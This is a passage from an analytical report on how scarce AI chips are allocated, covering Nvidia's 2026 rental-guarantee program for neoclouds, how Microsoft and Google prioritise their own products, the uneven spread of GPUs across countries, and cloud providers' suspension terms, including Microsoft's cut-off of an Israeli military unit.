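When Nvidia sells complete systems directly to a cloud company, the sale no longer goes through a server maker such as Dell. Nvidia then sets the price the buyer pays, picks the delivery date, and knows which building the machines are going to. It can also combine the sale with a loan guarantee or a condition about tenants, which is harder when Dell is the seller. But Nvidia also takes on jobs that server makers do now, such as installation, repairs and collecting late payments.

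Direct sales would probably add less to Nvidia's power to exclude buyers, because it can already exclude them by instructing the companies that build its servers. According to a Financial Times report that Faisal cites, Nvidia had these companies suspend deliveries to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand while it decided how to follow new export rules. Selling directly would help with finer choices, such as choosing between two acceptable customers in Texas.

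### The July 2026 program

On July 1, 2026, Nvidia began its most ambitious attempt to shape the cloud market, a program it calls a revenue-sharing and credit-support model. Nvidia sells chips to a cloud company, promises to rent back capacity that the company can't sell, and takes a share of what the chips earn. Nvidia had already made such a rental promise, known as a backstop, for $6.3 billion of CoreWeave's capacity in September 2025. Its rival AMD has made similar offers to cloud companies since 2025.

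The first two partners were building in the Asia-Pacific region. Sharon AI, an Australian company, is deploying up to 40,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Firmus plans a campus in Batam, Indonesia, that could grow to 360 megawatts and 170,000 chips, and it expects $25 billion to $30 billion in customer revenue over six years.

Nvidia justifies the program by arguing that young AI companies can't get compute because nobody will lend money to build it. In its announcement, Nvidia says that for these companies "even long-term commitments" have been "insufficient to unlock financing for compute." Even a startup with plenty of cash from investors can look like a bad tenant to a bank, because it could be out of business in two years.

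A neocloud can't borrow without a tenant, can't sign a tenant without money for equipment deposits, and can't rent data center space until it has both. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) report in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* that lenders would finance chips only if a hyperscaler or similarly creditworthy company signed or guaranteed the rental contract, usually for five years. Neoclouds therefore built for hyperscalers and the largest AI laboratories. Few still offered one-year rentals, and some of those that did asked for up to the full price in advance. This was a serious obstacle for companies that run AI models for other firms, because they generally refuse to commit for more than a year.

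This is good evidence for Nvidia's case, although Nishball and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, which sells advice to the lenders it describes. TechSpot also reports that lenders would finance chips only if a customer had already signed up for them, which stopped neoclouds from building ahead of demand. If so, the program could mainly help small developers by giving them somewhere to rent chips.

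### Who earns what

Nishball and colleagues describe a backstop that usually lasts six years, with a guaranteed price that falls as the chips age. In their example, Nvidia guarantees $3.68 an hour for each GB300 in the first year, and the neocloud rents the chip to a startup for $6.75 an hour.

1. The neocloud keeps everything up to the guaranteed price, which is $3.68.
2. The remaining $3.07 is shared. If Nvidia's share is 40%, it gets $1.23 and the neocloud gets $1.84.
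3. The neocloud therefore earns $5.52 an hour instead of $6.75.

For 1,000 chips rented all year, Nvidia would collect about $10.8 million on top of the price of the chips. Nvidia has never disclosed the real percentages, and each neocloud negotiates its own terms, so the 40% is only an illustration. In this model the neocloud earns a yearly return of about 25% on the project, compared with 41% if it could build the same thing without Nvidia's help. If it can't find tenants and has to rent everything to Nvidia, it roughly breaks even or loses a little.

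Sharon AI's deal suggests how low the real floor on rents is. The company disclosed a total backstop of $4.88 billion, which works out to roughly $2.30 per chip-hour for 40,000 chips over six years (about 2.1 billion chip-hours). A startup was paying far more than that to rent a new chip in 2026, so Nvidia's backstop would protect lenders if rents collapsed but not in an ordinary bad year.

### How a guarantee decides what a lender will build

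Lenders usually compare the cash a project will have each year with the interest and principal it must pay. According to Nishball and colleagues, they want the cash to be at least 1.3 times the payments, and they calculate this as if Nvidia were the neocloud's only tenant.

Suppose three neoclouds each want 1,000 chips. Each project costs $65 million, and each company asks a bank for $45.5 million, or 70%. At 6% interest over six years, the payments are about $9.25 million a year, so the bank wants to see at least $12 million of cash. Running the site costs $8 million a year. (These numbers are invented, but the $4.00 rent is Nishball and colleagues' estimate for a six-year contract, and the $2.33 floor is their figure for Sharon AI.)

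| Tenants | Rent the bank counts on | Yearly revenue | Cash after running costs | Cash ÷ payments | Does the bank lend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler, six-year contract | $4.00 an hour | $35.0 million | $27.0 million | 2.9 | yes |
| Startups, one-year contracts | none after the first year | not counted | not counted | not counted | no |
| Same startups, Nvidia backstop | $2.33 an hour | $20.4 million | $12.4 million | 1.3 | yes |

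The second company may well have the best business of the three. If it rented every chip for a year at $6.75 an hour, it would take in $59 million, far more than the first company gets from its hyperscaler. The bank still turns it down because nobody can promise what rents will be in the fourth year. The third company gets built because Nvidia signed, though it has the same tenants, chips and costs as the second.

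A leading neocloud can borrow without any particular tenant or guarantee, but it pays about 10% interest instead of just under 6%. In Nishball and colleagues' model, the higher rate cuts its pre-tax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%. Smaller companies would pay even higher rates. So a few well-known neoclouds can refuse Nvidia's terms and still build, though at a lower profit, while a new one probably can't build at all.

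A backstop therefore moves part of the lender's decision to Nvidia. If thirty neoclouds ask for one and Nvidia supports ten, the other twenty are likely to stay small, even if Nvidia would have filled their orders promptly. But before the program, most of the thirty would have needed a hyperscaler's signature, so Nvidia has given them a second way to get a loan. A startup that wants to avoid renting from Microsoft benefits from having one more company willing to guarantee neoclouds' loans, even if that company is selective.

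### Approved customers and the August pause

In August 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had told some cloud companies they could rent out its chips only to approved customers. Nvidia had also signaled that it preferred the capacity to go to several smaller AI firms instead of one large customer. Deborah Sophia of Reuters, summarizing the article, writes that the extent of control Nvidia sought annoyed some potential partners.

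Nishball and colleagues wrote in July that a neocloud was "of course free to rent to any other customer" for any length of time. The Journal's account may differ because they were describing the standard terms and the Journal was describing particular negotiations, or because Nvidia had become stricter. But they also say that renting everything to one customer for six years would go against the spirit of the program, because Nvidia wanted many buyers to be able to rent capacity on short terms.

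As guarantor, Nvidia pays if the tenants disappear, so it has a fair reason to care who they are. But a guarantor worried only about losing money would normally prefer what the lenders had been asking for, which was one tenant with an excellent credit rating and a long contract. Nvidia reportedly wanted the opposite. Its preference makes much more sense as an attempt to create a market with many buyers, none of them big enough to design its own chips.

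This is mostly good news for small AI developers. If the report is right, Nvidia was using its power over neoclouds to reserve capacity for companies like them. But it was still deciding which kinds of company could rent, and a medium-sized developer that needed a whole site would not have qualified.

According to the Journal's unnamed sources, Nvidia paused some of the deals in mid-August. Some employees had told current and potential customers that the program could attract antitrust scrutiny, and how far Nvidia could dictate its customers' business practices was a sensitive issue. No regulator had opened an inquiry, and the article didn't name the paused deals. Neither Sharon AI nor Firmus has said publicly whether its deal was among them.

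Nvidia responded that the business model "is still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand." Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* treats this as a denial, but notes that the Journal never said Nvidia had abandoned the program. The statement is compatible with a pause in some deals and doesn't address the approved customers. The Next Web points out that a pause would hurt the cloud companies with the fewest other ways to raise money, while hyperscalers would be largely unaffected.

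### How much Nvidia has at risk

In October 2026, The Information reported that Nvidia had more than $170 billion at risk in its support for neoclouds. According to Faisal, Nvidia's disclosed commitments to buy capacity from neoclouds totaled at most $32 billion a month later. The smaller figure covers only those commitments, so the larger one must also include other kinds of support.

| Commitment | Size | What could make Nvidia pay |
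|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave backstop (2025) | $6.3 billion | CoreWeave can't sell its capacity |
| Sharon AI backstop (2026) | $4.88 billion | Sharon AI can't sell its capacity |
| All purchasing commitments to neoclouds (November 2026) | up to $32 billion | the site opens and capacity goes unsold |
| Guarantees of AI cloud partners' leases (July 2026) | up to $3.5 billion | a partner stops paying for its building |
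| Guarantee for OpenAI's site in Ohio (August 2026) | about $105 billion | OpenAI stops paying for its building |

The rows partly overlap, because the $32 billion presumably includes backstops like Sharon AI's. The website The State of AI reported that the guarantee raised Nvidia's maximum lease exposure roughly thirtyfold, from $3.5 billion, and the Ohio figure is inferred from that. OpenAI isn't a neocloud, so a strict count would exclude that row, but even with it the last three rows total only about $140 billion. The remaining $30 billion or more might consist of investments in neoclouds, or of data centers that Nvidia leases itself. Jon Peddie Research quotes Kress as saying that Nvidia had signed leases of about 15 years and expected to pass them on to other companies.

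The $32 billion in commitments is also conditional on a neocloud finding financing, installing the equipment and getting Nvidia's approval. In August, Tom's Hardware put Nvidia's commitments at $36 billion. The total may have shrunk since then as some deals fell through, or the two figures may cover slightly different things.

These sums are not forecasts of Nvidia's losses. If Nvidia had to honor the whole Sharon AI backstop, it would pay $4.88 billion for the use of 40,000 chips, which it could put to work on its own research or rent out. Its loss would be the difference between the guaranteed price and what the chips were then worth.

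Rents in late 2026 were still well above the floors. Faisal gives $7.19 an hour for a B300, a close relative of the GB300, after a fall of about 7% in a month. Even with the $3.68 first-year guarantee in Nishball and colleagues' example, rents would have to drop by almost half before a fully rented neocloud needed Nvidia's money. A neocloud with empty machines could need it much sooner. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in November, which makes empty machines seem more likely than they did in the summer.

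If demand for AI collapses, Nvidia's guarantees could all come due together, because neoclouds would lose tenants just as Nvidia's own sales fell. Nvidia would then have a strong incentive to keep the neoclouds it has guaranteed in business, partly because its guarantees would otherwise cost it more. It could send them the newest chips or steer customers to them, which would put neoclouds without a guarantee at a disadvantage. So far, no report shows Nvidia acting on this incentive.

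Nvidia's guarantees also bring it exclusivity, in addition to revenue. The Ohio campus, which will have about 4.25 gigawatts of power, must host only Nvidia equipment under 20-year leases to OpenAI, with limited exceptions. If AMD or Google made a better chip in 2032, OpenAI couldn't install it there unless an exception applied.

Other lenders may take over some of this work. Nvidia said in August that it was setting up independent financing platforms with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. It hopes they will raise over $500 billion of outside money, but the final agreements weren't yet signed. A separate company would buy the chips, lease them to an AI company, and borrow against the lease payments (Fortune, 2026). If the investors choose the projects themselves, Nvidia will have less say in which ones get built. If they fund only projects that Nvidia recommends,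 it will keep its influence while others bear any losses.

### Does the queue still describe what happens?

Huang's rule applies to purchase orders, so Nvidia could follow it strictly and still use its guarantees to decide which neoclouds can afford to order.

The reported customer lists would be harder to reconcile with the rule, because in a real queue the buyer's customers don't matter as long as the sale is legal and the order is genuine. If a list can move a neocloud up or down the queue, Nvidia has a second criterion that Huang didn't mention in April 2026. He may have described the practice accurately at the time, and the export rules and the threat of a surplus may have changed it since.

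The best evidence that Nvidia picks among customers is on the record. On November 17, 2026, Kress told investors that Nvidia had supported the growth of neoclouds and would "continue to be disciplined and selective in our support." Together with the requirement that Nvidia approve each commitment, this amounts to saying that Nvidia will help some neoclouds and not others. It doesn't prove that Nvidia turns away buyers who can pay without its help.

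There is strong evidence that companies use their own criteria to decide who gets financing, but only moderate evidence that they do so to decide who gets chips. Nvidia still has a lot of influence over neoclouds, almost none over Microsoft, and an indirect effect on the startups that rent from either. If a startup's neocloud fails to get a backstop, the startup can look for another neocloud, as long as others have capacity.

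### How much depends on Huang

Faisal writes that Huang has always treated the allocation of chips as a personal decision. The Information's own account, *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*, says only that he has always kept a close eye on how Nvidia divides chips among its cloud customers, which doesn't necessarily mean he makes each decision himself. Still, Nvidia is unusually centralized. Huang has about 60 direct reports, and Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, say that he makes all the big decisions and that few of his executives can do much without him.

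On November 8, 2026, Nvidia began investigating Huang after he admitted to an affair with a senior executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that the US government suspects her of being a Chinese spy and that Megaspeed had bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers. Huang resigned within days, and Kress took over temporarily. On November 23 the board voted unanimously to bring him back, saying that information from the US government had left it confident he posed no national security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *'I can't wait to get back to work'*).

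His absence is a poor test of how much he personally controls who gets chips, because it lasted less than two weeks and Nvidia was shipping chips that customers had ordered months earlier. Nobody has reported that a neocloud gained or lost an allocation because he left. The share prices of Nvidia's biggest rivals jumped when he resigned, according to Tangermann, but investors might have been thinking about his talent for engineering and managing suppliers. Kress promised to be selective while he was away, which suggests that choosing among neoclouds is company policy and would continue without him.

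The episode is more informative about oversight. When one person can influence billions of dollars of scarce supply, a private relationship with a customer is a problem even if it never changes a delivery, because customers further back in the queue can't tell whether it has. A written order of priority that an outsider could inspect would solve this problem. The changes Nvidia announced a week after Huang's return don't include one. Its chief security officer and the head of its new national security team will report to Huang, and its new chief compliance officer will report to both Huang and the board.

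## How cloud companies divide capacity between customers and themselves

A neocloud that gets 1,000 chips from Nvidia has to rent them out, because it has no other business. Microsoft, Google and Amazon can rent chips to customers, run their own AI products on them, give them to their own researchers, or promise them to a large AI developer in which they own shares. In a shortage, giving more chips to one of these uses leaves fewer for the others.

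Renting is the easiest use to value. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a GB300 rents for $4.00 an hour on a six-year contract, which brings in about $35,000 a year if the chip is rented all year. In an invented example, the same chip could instead serve 200 subscribers to the cloud company's own AI assistant, each paying $20 a month. It would then bring in $48,000 a year (200 × $20 × 12), and some of the subscribers might buy other software too. A chip given to researchers earns nothing this year, but it may help produce the model that the company sells next year.

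### Microsoft serves its own products first

Microsoft has been unusually open about how it prioritizes computing capacity. In October 2025 its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that Azure, its cloud business, probably accounted for most of the revenue lost to the shortage. She said Microsoft had been short of buildings and electricity, rather than chips, for several years, and that demand kept growing faster than it could build.

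Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said on the company's January 2026 earnings call that new chips go first to Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, its AI assistants for office work and programming. Research and development comes next, and Azure gets the remainder. She suggested that investors treat her Azure forecast as "an allocated capacity guide", meaning that it reflects how much capacity Microsoft will give Azure, which is less than customers want to rent.

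Azure's revenue grew 39% in the last quarter of 2025. She said the figure would have been "over 40" if Microsoft had given Azure all the GPUs that came online in the second half of that year.

Azure is so large that even a small difference in its growth rate is worth a lot of money. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026) gives Azure's revenue for the September quarter of 2026, which implies about $22.4 billion a year earlier. Azure therefore probably took in about $25 billion in the December quarter of 2025, up from $18 billion a year earlier, and each extra percentage point of growth was worth about $180 million. At $4.00 an hour per chip, $180 million would rent roughly 20,000 top-end chips for three months, which is enough for a serious training run.

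Customers probably missed out on more capacity than Hood's figure suggests. "Over 40" is only a minimum, many of the new chips had been running for only part of the quarter, and she left out the older chips that Microsoft's own products were already using.

Azure's customers still got more compute every quarter. Azure's growth rose to 40% in the first quarter of 2026, 43% in the second and 48% in the third. Between the start of the year and its July 2026 call, Microsoft quadrupled the amount of Copilot work its equipment could handle, and Hood said Azure quickly sold any capacity freed up by such efficiency gains. But Azure's growth has become a less reliable measure of how much compute outsiders get, because part of it comes from one of Microsoft's own products. GitHub Copilot began charging by usage in June, and Hood said this had raised Azure's results.

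According to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the company gives frontier research at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, first priority for computing capacity, even though this can limit cloud sales in the short term. Google Cloud's revenue still grew 82% in the second quarter of 2026, to $24.8 billion. Pichai also said that Google plans its infrastructure two to three years ahead, so a customer who can't get chips today may be short of them because of a forecast Google made in 2024.

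These statements are strong evidence that cloud companies use their own criteria to divide capacity. The shortage forced Microsoft and Google to choose, and they chose differently, with no government involved. The statements are weaker evidence that cloud companies keep competitors out, because most companies would serve their own products first. Microsoft also rents out models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, all of which compete with its own. A startup building a rival to Copilot does have reason to worry, because Copilot gets chips first. But every other Azure customer also waits behind Copilot, and nobody has shown that Microsoft makes rivals wait longer.

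### The customers Microsoft turned down

On Microsoft's October 2025 call with analysts, one asked its chief executive, Satya Nadella, about talk that another hyperscaler had taken business that should have been Microsoft's. Nadella replied that Microsoft turns down some demand it could serve because it doesn't want too much of its business to come from one customer, location or type of equipment. He said that serving a customer that wants only AI chips, with no storage or ordinary computing, isn't "a long-term business we want to be in".

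He was still making the argument a year later. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, quotes him dismissing cloud companies that rely on "four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you". He said Microsoft would still take very large orders if the price was right, but would otherwise wait and build up a broader set of customers.

This is about the clearest evidence that a supplier passes over customers who can pay. However, the customers Nadella described are giant AI developers, and his policy leaves more room for everyone else. The refusals also don't seem to have harmed those developers much, since developers that large can find another cloud company willing to build for them. The analyst didn't name the other hyperscaler, but Oracle, which has a $300 billion contract with OpenAI, fits the description.

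### What a renter has to promise

A cloud company can also narrow its customer base without refusing anyone, by setting terms that only some customers can meet. The most important terms are the minimum number of chips, the minimum contract length, and the share of the price due in advance.

Lenders prefer five-year "take-or-pay" contracts, under which the customer pays whether or not it uses the chips. According to Nishball and colleagues, large AI laboratories can commit for three years or more, but venture-funded startups want a big cluster for a short time so that they can quickly reach their next funding round.

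The table compares three customers that each want the same cluster of 1,000 GB300 chips. The prices are Nishball and colleagues' estimates of $6.75 an hour for a one-year contract and $4.00 for a six-year contract. The 100% prepayment is the highest they report. The laboratory's 5% prepayment, the one-year minimum and the time each customer needs are invented.

| Customer | Needs the chips for | Has to sign for | Total price | Paid up front | Price per chip-hour used |
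|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | 1 year | 1 year | $59.1 million | $59.1 million | $6.75 |
| University group | 3 months | 1 year | $59.1 million | $59.1 million | $27.00 |
| Large laboratory | 6 years | 6 years | $210.2 million | $10.5 million | $4.00 |

The laboratory commits more than three times as much money as the startup but pays less than a fifth as much up front. It would still pay less up front than the startup if it prepaid any share below 28% of its commitment (59.1 ÷ 210.2).

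The university group does worst because it pays for nine months it doesn't need, unless the contract lets it rent out the spare time. If a minimum size forced it to take 200 chips when it needed 100, it would also pay double for each one it used. A $5 million grant would be too small for the one-year contract, but at $6.75 an hour it would cover the whole cluster for 31 days.

Nishball and colleagues say demand was so strong that a neocloud could set the prepayment high enough to buy all the equipment. The customer then pays for machines that the neocloud owns and can rent to someone else the following year.

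Startups that can't meet these terms often settle for fewer chips than they need, a different model of chip, or a start date far in the future. These deals wouldn't appear in a count of refusals, even if cloud companies published one.

The terms seem to depend heavily on the shortage, as the commercial account predicts. In August 2026, The Information's *Nebius and CoreWeave Tout Short-Term Cloud Deals, While AWS Goes Long* reported that two of the largest neoclouds were promoting shorter rentals while Amazon's cloud business moved toward longer ones. If the unsold servers reported in November are widespread, neoclouds will find it hard to keep asking for a year's rent in advance.

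### What the large partnerships reserve

Microsoft depends heavily on one AI developer, though Nadella talks of a broad customer base. At the end of 2025 it had $625 billion of signed contracts still to fulfill, and about 45% of that, or $281 billion, was from OpenAI. That sum would rent about 1.3 million GB300s for six years at $4.00 an hour each. This is only a rough guide to scale, since OpenAI also buys storage and ordinary computing from Microsoft and may well pay less for chips.

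Hood said in January that some of Microsoft's largest customers had contracts for GPUs covering the chips' entire useful life. Microsoft spreads the cost of its servers over six years, so by the time a startup could rent one of those chips, it would be nearly obsolete. But Microsoft buys most of the equipment for a contract shortly before the contract starts. It would have bought fewer chips without OpenAI's reservation, so the reservation doesn't simply take chips from Azure's other customers. It leaves fewer chips for other buyers only if the world's supply is short, as it was for most of 2026.

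The two companies revised their agreement in April 2026. On that month's call, Microsoft listed what it now gets:

- use of OpenAI's models without paying royalties until 2032
- a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, while Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its own
- OpenAI's business as a large cloud customer
- any rise in the value of its OpenAI shares

OpenAI and Microsoft no longer rely only on each other. OpenAI also rents from Oracle and plans to lease the Ohio site that Nvidia is guaranteeing, and Microsoft sells access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic, which already had a deal with Amazon, committed in November 2025 to buy computing from Microsoft as well. Microsoft gained $3.2 billion on its stake in Anthropic in one quarter of 2026. Two or three cloud companies can now each profit from a leading laboratory's success, which gives the laboratory bargaining power that ordinary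 startups lack.

A cloud company that owns shares in a customer also has a financial incentive to favor that customer, even without a policy of doing so. In a hypothetical case, two developers each offer $100 million for the same chips, and the cloud company owns 10% of one of them. If getting the chips would make that developer worth $200 million more, the cloud company's stake would gain $20 million in value. The other developer would have to offer $120 million to match that.

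Microsoft says that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 came from customers other than frontier model companies, the developers of the most advanced AI. The frontier companies' share of revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform, could be higher, because the $214 billion total also includes subscriptions to office software. The remaining tenth is a little over $21 billion. If the frontier companies spent all of that on Azure, they provided about a fifth of its revenue, and presumably a larger share of its revenue from AI chips.

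Their share may be falling, though. Microsoft's undelivered business grew to $678 billion by the end of June, and all the growth since March came from other customers. If OpenAI's part stayed at about $281 billion, its share fell from 45% to 41%.

### Which countries have the chips

Cloud companies also decide where to build, and the largest of them have no AI chips in most countries. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins studied this in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Oxford, 2024), using an October 2023 census of six American and Chinese cloud companies. They later used the same census to study international conflict. They went through each company's website and ordering pages to list its cloud regions, the groups of data centers a customer can choose between, and recorded which of five Nvidia chips a customer could rent in each. They also interviewed ten experts, three of them from hyperscalers.

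They found 187 regions in 39 countries (counting Hong Kong separately from China). Only 101 of the regions, in 30 countries, offered any of the chips.

| Best Nvidia chip available | Number of countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| H100, from 2023 | 2 | United States, Netherlands |
| A100, from 2020 | 15 | China, Japan, India, United Kingdom |
| V100, from 2017 | 13 | Brazil, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan |
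| None | 9 | Norway, Poland, Spain, United Arab Emirates |

China had 27 cloud regions with GPUs and the United States had 22. Together they had almost as many as the rest of the world. But eight of the nine regions with H100s were in the United States. Even Taiwan, where TSMC is based, had just one region with GPUs, and it offered only the V100.

The census counts a region with a hundred chips the same as a region with a hundred thousand. Cloud companies keep the number of chips in each region highly confidential, and none of the interviewees could or would disclose it. Most thought American regions had more of each type of chip than regions elsewhere, so an exact count would probably look even more unequal. But the census left out Google's TPUs, privately owned clusters and all the smaller cloud companies.

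American export controls explain why China had no H100s, but not why Brazil and Switzerland had none. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that new chips reach American data centers first because Nvidia sells most easily there, and that developers doing advanced training were already concentrated in the United States. Cloud companies then had good reason to keep building near those customers. If so, the uneven distribution of chips results mostly from many ordinary business decisions rather than a plan to leave Brazil with older ones.

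A country without AI chips may still have access to them. A developer in São Paulo can rent an H100 in Virginia over the internet, unless the data has to stay in Brazil or the delay matters. But Brazil lacks control over those chips, because a government can inspect a data center, or order it to keep serving local hospitals, much more easily on its own territory than abroad. The study is therefore better evidence about which governments can regulate AI chips than about which developers can use them.

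The map has also changed since 2023. Microsoft opened 88 data centers in the year to June 2026, including 31 on five continents in the last three months. Firmus, a cloud company that Nvidia supports with rental guarantees, has a cluster of 18,000 GB300s in Melbourne, according to Nishball and colleagues. It also plans a campus in Indonesia, where the census found no chips newer than the V100. Repeating the census with the same six companies would miss both sites. Smaller cloud companies and the companies that guarantee their loans now also affect where chips go.

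### Who gets chips inside the company

Nvidia's own researchers are short of chips too. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads its applied deep learning research, said in April 2026 that his team's main complaint was that it wanted more GPUs. In *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs* (Goldman, 2026), he describes Jensen Huang telling him, "I'm sorry, Bryan, but those are sold."

Nvidia therefore puts customers ahead of its own researchers, roughly the reverse of Microsoft and Google. This makes sense for a company that earns its money by selling chips, and it lends some support to Huang's claim that Nvidia honors orders once it has accepted them. Catanzaro says the shortage also pushed his team to make its Nemotron models, which anyone can download, run efficiently on fewer chips.

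There doesn't seem to be a strict queue inside Nvidia, however. Catanzaro said that Nemotron got more support once colleagues understood why it mattered, and he argues for chips by telling them the project is about Nvidia's future. A team with a less persuasive leader, or a project harder to connect to sales, would presumably get fewer chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has called the job of dividing up GPUs "pain and suffering".

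Safety research is especially likely to lose out in competition for compute, because it rarely brings in revenue. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by that date, to be used over four years, to a new team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never delivered this share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then broke up the team.

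The promise was also smaller than it sounded because it covered a fixed amount of compute. If OpenAI's total grew tenfold over the four years, 20% of the 2023 amount would be only 2% of the later total. OpenAI never published figures that would have let outsiders check whether it kept the promise.

A startup that can't get chips from Microsoft can ask Oracle or CoreWeave. Safety researchers at an AI company usually can't turn to another provider, even with their own funding, because they need to study unreleased models that the company won't let them run anywhere else.

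## When a company refuses or cuts off a customer under its own policy

A cloud company's contracts also let it stop serving an existing customer, even when chips are plentiful and no law or government requires it to. If it cuts off a paying customer under those conditions for breaking the company's own rules, it is plainly exercising discretion.

### What the standard contracts allow

Most customers accept a standard contract when they open an account. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, can end its standard contract for any reason with 30 days' notice (AWS, 2026). It can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably determines that the customer has materially broken the agreement, hasn't paid, poses a security risk or could expose AWS to legal liability. AWS revised the agreement in August 2026 but kept its right to suspend for a material breach, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*.

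AWS can also end the service immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities". A request is weaker than an order, so the contract would let AWS act on an official's phone call without waiting for a court. The clause gives AWS a private power, but it also makes it easier for a government to act through AWS.

CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) prohibits crime, fraud and harassment, along with harmful activities that would damage CoreWeave's reputation. Customers need written permission to use its services for cryptocurrency mining, security research or malware research. An AI developer would probably need this permission to test whether its model could write a computer virus.

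Google has the clearest appeals process. When Google suspends a project, the customer's running work shuts down, according to its *Project suspension guidelines*. The customer can then explain what it has done to fix the problem, and Google promises an answer within two business days in most cases.

| Clause | AWS | Google Cloud | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Anything against the law or AWS's policies | Violating other people's legal rights, among other things | Illegal or harmful activity, plus similar uses the policy doesn't list |
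| Suspension | Immediate, if AWS reasonably finds a breach or risk | Running work stops | Immediate, even for an accidental violation |
| Notice | Given when the suspension starts | Email; no advance warning in an emergency | Not required before suspending for misuse |
| Appeal | None in the suspension clause | Staff review, usually within two business days | No internal process; lawsuits go to New York courts |
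| Liability | At most 12 months' payments, and none for unavailability | Left to the customer's main contract | At most 12 months' payments, and none for indirect losses |

A wrongly suspended startup would probably recover little of what it lost, since AWS accepts no liability for lost revenue. The startup would still owe any charges that built up during the suspension. For 1,000 chips at $6.75 an hour each, the charges could reach $162,000 a day.

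Losing its files could hurt a developer more than losing access to the chips. After an ordinary termination, AWS gives customers 30 days to retrieve their data, but it doesn't promise this when it ends a contract for cause. A developer can resume training on other chips if it has a saved copy of its partly trained model. If the only copy was on AWS, the developer may have to start again.

Under CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022), the company can cancel a customer's advance reservation of chips for a material violation and refund the unused part. But it then charges for the time already used at its on-demand price and deducts that charge from the refund.

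Suppose a startup prepays $59.1 million for 1,000 chips for a year, and CoreWeave cancels after six months. The on-demand price is $9.00 an hour instead of the $6.75 the startup paid. (The $9.00 is invented.)

1. The unused six months are worth $29.6 million.
2. The startup has used 4.38 million chip-hours (1,000 × 4,380). Repricing them at $9.00 adds $2.25 an hour, or $9.9 million.
3. The refund is therefore $19.7 million.

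The wording also permits a much harsher reading, in which CoreWeave deducts the full $39.4 million on-demand price of the first six months. The unused half is worth less than that, so the startup would get nothing back.

### What OpenAI negotiated

Large customers can get very different terms. In its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, CoreWeave gave up most of its power to suspend the customer. It can still suspend service to obey a court or a regulator's binding demand, but not in response to a request. It can also do so for reasons such as maintenance planned by agreement with OpenAI and events outside its control. If it suspends service, CoreWeave must tell OpenAI immediately, share what it knows about the cause and restore service as soon as it reasonably can. If a law enforcement order caused the suspension, CoreWeave must help OpenAI challenge it.

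CoreWeave agreed that it cannot end its contract with OpenAI on the grounds that OpenAI or its users broke the law or the acceptable-use policy while using the service. Its only remedy is to have OpenAI cover the resulting legal claims. If either side ends the contract for another reason, CoreWeave must keep the service running for a transition period.

Meta's *Master Services Agreement* with CoreWeave is less favorable to the customer than OpenAI's. CoreWeave can temporarily limit Meta's access at its "sole discretion" for emergency maintenance or to protect its network, and a violation of the acceptable-use policy counts as a breach. Meta is much richer than OpenAI, so money alone doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps Meta, which has many data centers of its own, didn't think better terms were worth negotiating for.

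These contracts weaken the case for relying on cloud companies' terms of service to police the most dangerous uses of AI, because a developer of frontier models can negotiate those terms away. A five-person startup probably can't, so it is much more subject to its supplier's judgment about proper use.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from a unit of Israel's defense ministry. The Guardian had reported on August 6 that the Israeli military was using Azure to store recordings of civilians' phone calls obtained through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review on August 15, and on September 25 its president told employees that the company had disabled certain subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

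Microsoft based the cut-off on its own standard terms, which prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Smith cited no law or government order. He wrote that Microsoft, like every company, decides "what products and services to offer to our customers." He explained the reasons publicly and kept the cut-off narrow, leaving Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel in place. He gave no date or conditions for restoring the services.

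This is strong evidence that a cloud company can refuse even a government on its own authority, but much weaker evidence that the refusal stopped anything. The unit, known as Unit 8200, appears to have moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data center within days of the Guardian's article. The newspaper later reported, citing intelligence sources, that the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* reproduces part of that report. Amazon didn't respond to the Guardian's questions.

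Microsoft also couldn't easily check what its customer was doing. Smith said that the company had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the unit's data, because it respects customers' privacy. The records showed that the unit used storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's story. He thanked the newspaper because its sources knew things Microsoft couldn't see. Enforcing an acceptable-use policy may therefore depend on whether a journalist investigates the customer, and an AI developer quietly training a dangerous model might not attract that attention.

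### Nayara Energy's two suppliers

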